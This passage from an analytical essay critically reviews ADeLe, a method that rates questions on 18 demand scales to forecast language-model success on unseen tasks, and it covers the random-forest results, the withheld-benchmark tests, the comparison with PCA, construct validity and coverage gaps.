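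They then ran 15 models on all the questions. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% right and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. A model's ability on a scale, such as knowledge of natural science, comes from its own answers:

1. At each level of the scale, keep only the questions that have no higher rating on any other scale.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the model got right.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to the shares.
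4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. (In practice the researchers use the area under the curve, which is almost the same number for a model that nearly always answers the easiest questions correctly.)

A model that got 95, 88, 73, 50 and 27% right at levels 1 to 5 would have an ability of 4. For Llama 3.1 405B and natural science, 3,785 questions qualify. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability is 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

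### From ratings to a forecast

The simplest forecast needs no further training. For each of the 18 scales, it computes 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's demand. The result is 50% when the two are equal. The forecast is the average of these 18 results and the chance of guessing correctly, using a type of mean that gives low values extra weight. Zhou and colleagues describe this version in the paper's supplement.

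A model that lacks one essential ability should usually fail, but the formula lowers its predicted chance of success only slightly. Suppose an open-ended question has 18 demands, and a model exceeds 17 of them by three levels but falls two levels short on the other. The best-performing version of the formula gives the model a 70% chance of success, compared with 77% if it had exceeded all 18 by three levels.

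The main method uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of checks to the ratings, such as whether logical reasoning is above level 3. Each model has its own forest, trained on that model's right and wrong answers and tested on withheld questions, tasks and benchmarks.

They compared it with two methods that work from the question's text. One is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that they trained to predict success. The other is a random forest that uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The supplement adds a much simpler baseline, in which GPT-4o rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

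The first figure in each cell below is the chance that a question the model got right had a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure in brackets is the calibration error, which is the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate. Both figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | New questions, known tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
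|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Trained language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 (under 0.01) | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.70 (0.09) |

(The supplement's captions for withheld tasks and withheld benchmarks appear to be swapped. The table follows the comparison figures quoted in them.)

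The 19 ratings lose much less accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks than the two text-based methods do. The embeddings do slightly worse than guessing, probably because leaving out a hard benchmark makes the training questions easier on average, so the forest predicts too high a success rate on the hard one.

On withheld benchmarks, the baseline that uses a single difficulty rating achieves about four fifths of the full method's improvement over guessing. The full method's remaining advantage depends on the kind of model. For the nine models that are not trained to reason at length before answering, the simple averages are 0.77 with all the ratings and 0.68 with the single one. For the six reasoning models, they are 0.70 and 0.69. Today's leading models are reasoning models, so using all the ratings may help little with them.

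Many of the scales also add little to the forecasts. A forest trained on only the six most important ratings reaches 0.74 on withheld benchmarks. A forest trained on only atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not abilities, reaches 0.64.

### How new the withheld tasks were

The figures for withheld tasks are less impressive than they look, because related tasks often stayed in the training data. Fourteen of the 63 tasks are subjects within MMLU-Pro, so a random forest tested on physics had been trained on chemistry and mathematics questions in the same format. Withholding whole benchmarks is a better test, but there are only 20 benchmarks, and six come from one collection about reasoning with dates and times.

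The researchers also removed more than a quarter of the questions they first sampled, mostly because GPT-4o judged the question or its official answer poor, or because two AI graders disagreed about a response. This is reasonable for measuring abilities, but a real new task would include such questions, so forecasts for it would probably be less accurate.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), a summary by one of the institutions involved, describes the predictions for specific new tasks as accurate. But on withheld benchmarks, the method rates the wrong answer as more likely to be correct in one in four pairs of right and wrong answers. Forecasts of a model's total score could be more accurate, because errors on individual questions partly cancel out. The calibration error of 0.04 is encouraging, but it pools many questions,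 so forecasts that are too high for one benchmark could offset forecasts that are too low for another. The research group would need the error in each benchmark's total score, which the main results do not include.

They also include no comparison with capability vectors. Such a comparison could use the same 20 benchmarks, withholding each in turn and giving the capability-vector method a few models' scores on it. But with only 15 models, it would be a weak test of PCA.

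### Do rated demands escape the population problem?

Zhou and colleagues object to PCA and factor analysis because the results depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table. In a blog post about their method, ADeLe, they explain that this matters more for AI than for people because human abilities have a fairly stable structure, whereas each year's models differ from the last. An ability that all of one generation's models have, or that all of them lack, cannot appear as a component, although it may clearly separate later models.

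An ability estimated from rated questions doesn't change when other models are added or removed. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural science, for example, depends only on Llama's own answers.

This is an advantage for tracking progress over many years. It matters less for a single forecast, because an analyst can fix the PCA weights and use them to score new models. The fixed weights may become outdated, but a set of questions may too if the newest models find it easy.

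The rated abilities also depend partly on the benchmarks. The supplement acknowledges that keeping only questions dominated by one scale makes the curves depend on how demands correlate across the collection. If hard science questions also tend to require difficult calculations, a model that is poor at calculation will be rated too low on scientific knowledge.

The forests depend on the models and benchmarks too. Logical reasoning is the second most important rating for the Llama models and the fifth for OpenAI's, but it is not among the top ten for DeepSeek's. The best way to turn a new question's ratings into a forecast depends on which models exist, even though the ratings themselves don't.

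The ADeLe Team also argue that it is inconsistent to call language models' performance jagged while crediting them with only one to three abilities. But one component can combine many abilities that improve together. The strong results with six ratings suggest that a few ratings can likewise cover many demands that vary together.

### Who chose the scales, and who applied them

People chose the 18 scales, adapting earlier lists from psychology, animal cognition and AI. They counted two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a high level of one but not the other. The ADeLe Team say the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers test how well the scales predict. Their own results suggest the choice can matter a good deal. Bloom's taxonomy, a list of six levels of learning used in education, reached only 0.58 on withheld benchmarks, well below a plain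 difficulty rating.

Good prediction also doesn't prove that a scale measures what its name suggests. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should first state how an ability should relate to others, then check whether the measurements follow that pattern. For "modelling other minds", they might predict which separate tests of social reasoning the scale should correlate with. The evidence for that scale is also thin, because it is the dominant demand in only about 300 of the collection's questions.

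The levels are approximate. To make them comparable across scales, the preprint uses a rule of thumb that about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and so on. Yet it suggests level 4, or one person in 1,000, for a puzzle that most school-age children can solve, in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces the rule with estimates based on people's success rates, though it uses a language model to extrapolate from the people tested to the world's population.

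Using a language model as the rater seems to be a smaller problem. Five of the preprint's authors rated 50 sampled questions per scale, with three people rating each question. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed the result on withheld benchmarks (0.74), and even the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.71. These checks cannot rule out errors that the raters share, such as overestimating how hard a technical-sounding question is. The human check would have been stronger if some of the raters had not helped design the scales.

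### Demands that the ratings miss

Two questions with identical ratings can have very different success rates if the task requires something that is not on the list. The current scales cover only text, so they leave out vision and robotics, and Zhou and colleagues say that they do not fully cover navigation. They also leave out what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring these tendencies as well.

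Even an ability on the list can be hard to measure. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a related method with eight abilities and 19,535 questions. Every question requires language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. A model that answers nearly all of them correctly might have a language ability of 3 or of 6, and the paper raises the question of whether such abilities can be estimated correctly.

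The same problem arises for the strongest models at the top of the scales. Zhou and colleagues had few good questions at level 5, and the best models still answered many of them correctly, so the researchers estimated abilities above 5 by extending the curve beyond the data. They assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave that point half the weight in the fit. Their strongest model was a December 2024 version of o1. The ADeLe Team have since called for new versions of the scales because models and agents have become much more powerful.

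No independent group appears to have repeated the test on withheld benchmarks. *Scales++* uses 16 of the scales to choose questions from known benchmarks, so its results do not show how well ratings predict a new task.

The research group's long computer jobs would be a hard case for this method. The group would first have to run each model on thousands of rated questions, or on the 6,179 in the project's shorter version, though this would probably cost less than running long jobs. It could then rate its new jobs without running any model on them. But the forests would have learned only from questions that a model answers in one go. The volume scale would reflect a job's length, but no scale covers recovering from a mistake made an hour earlier.
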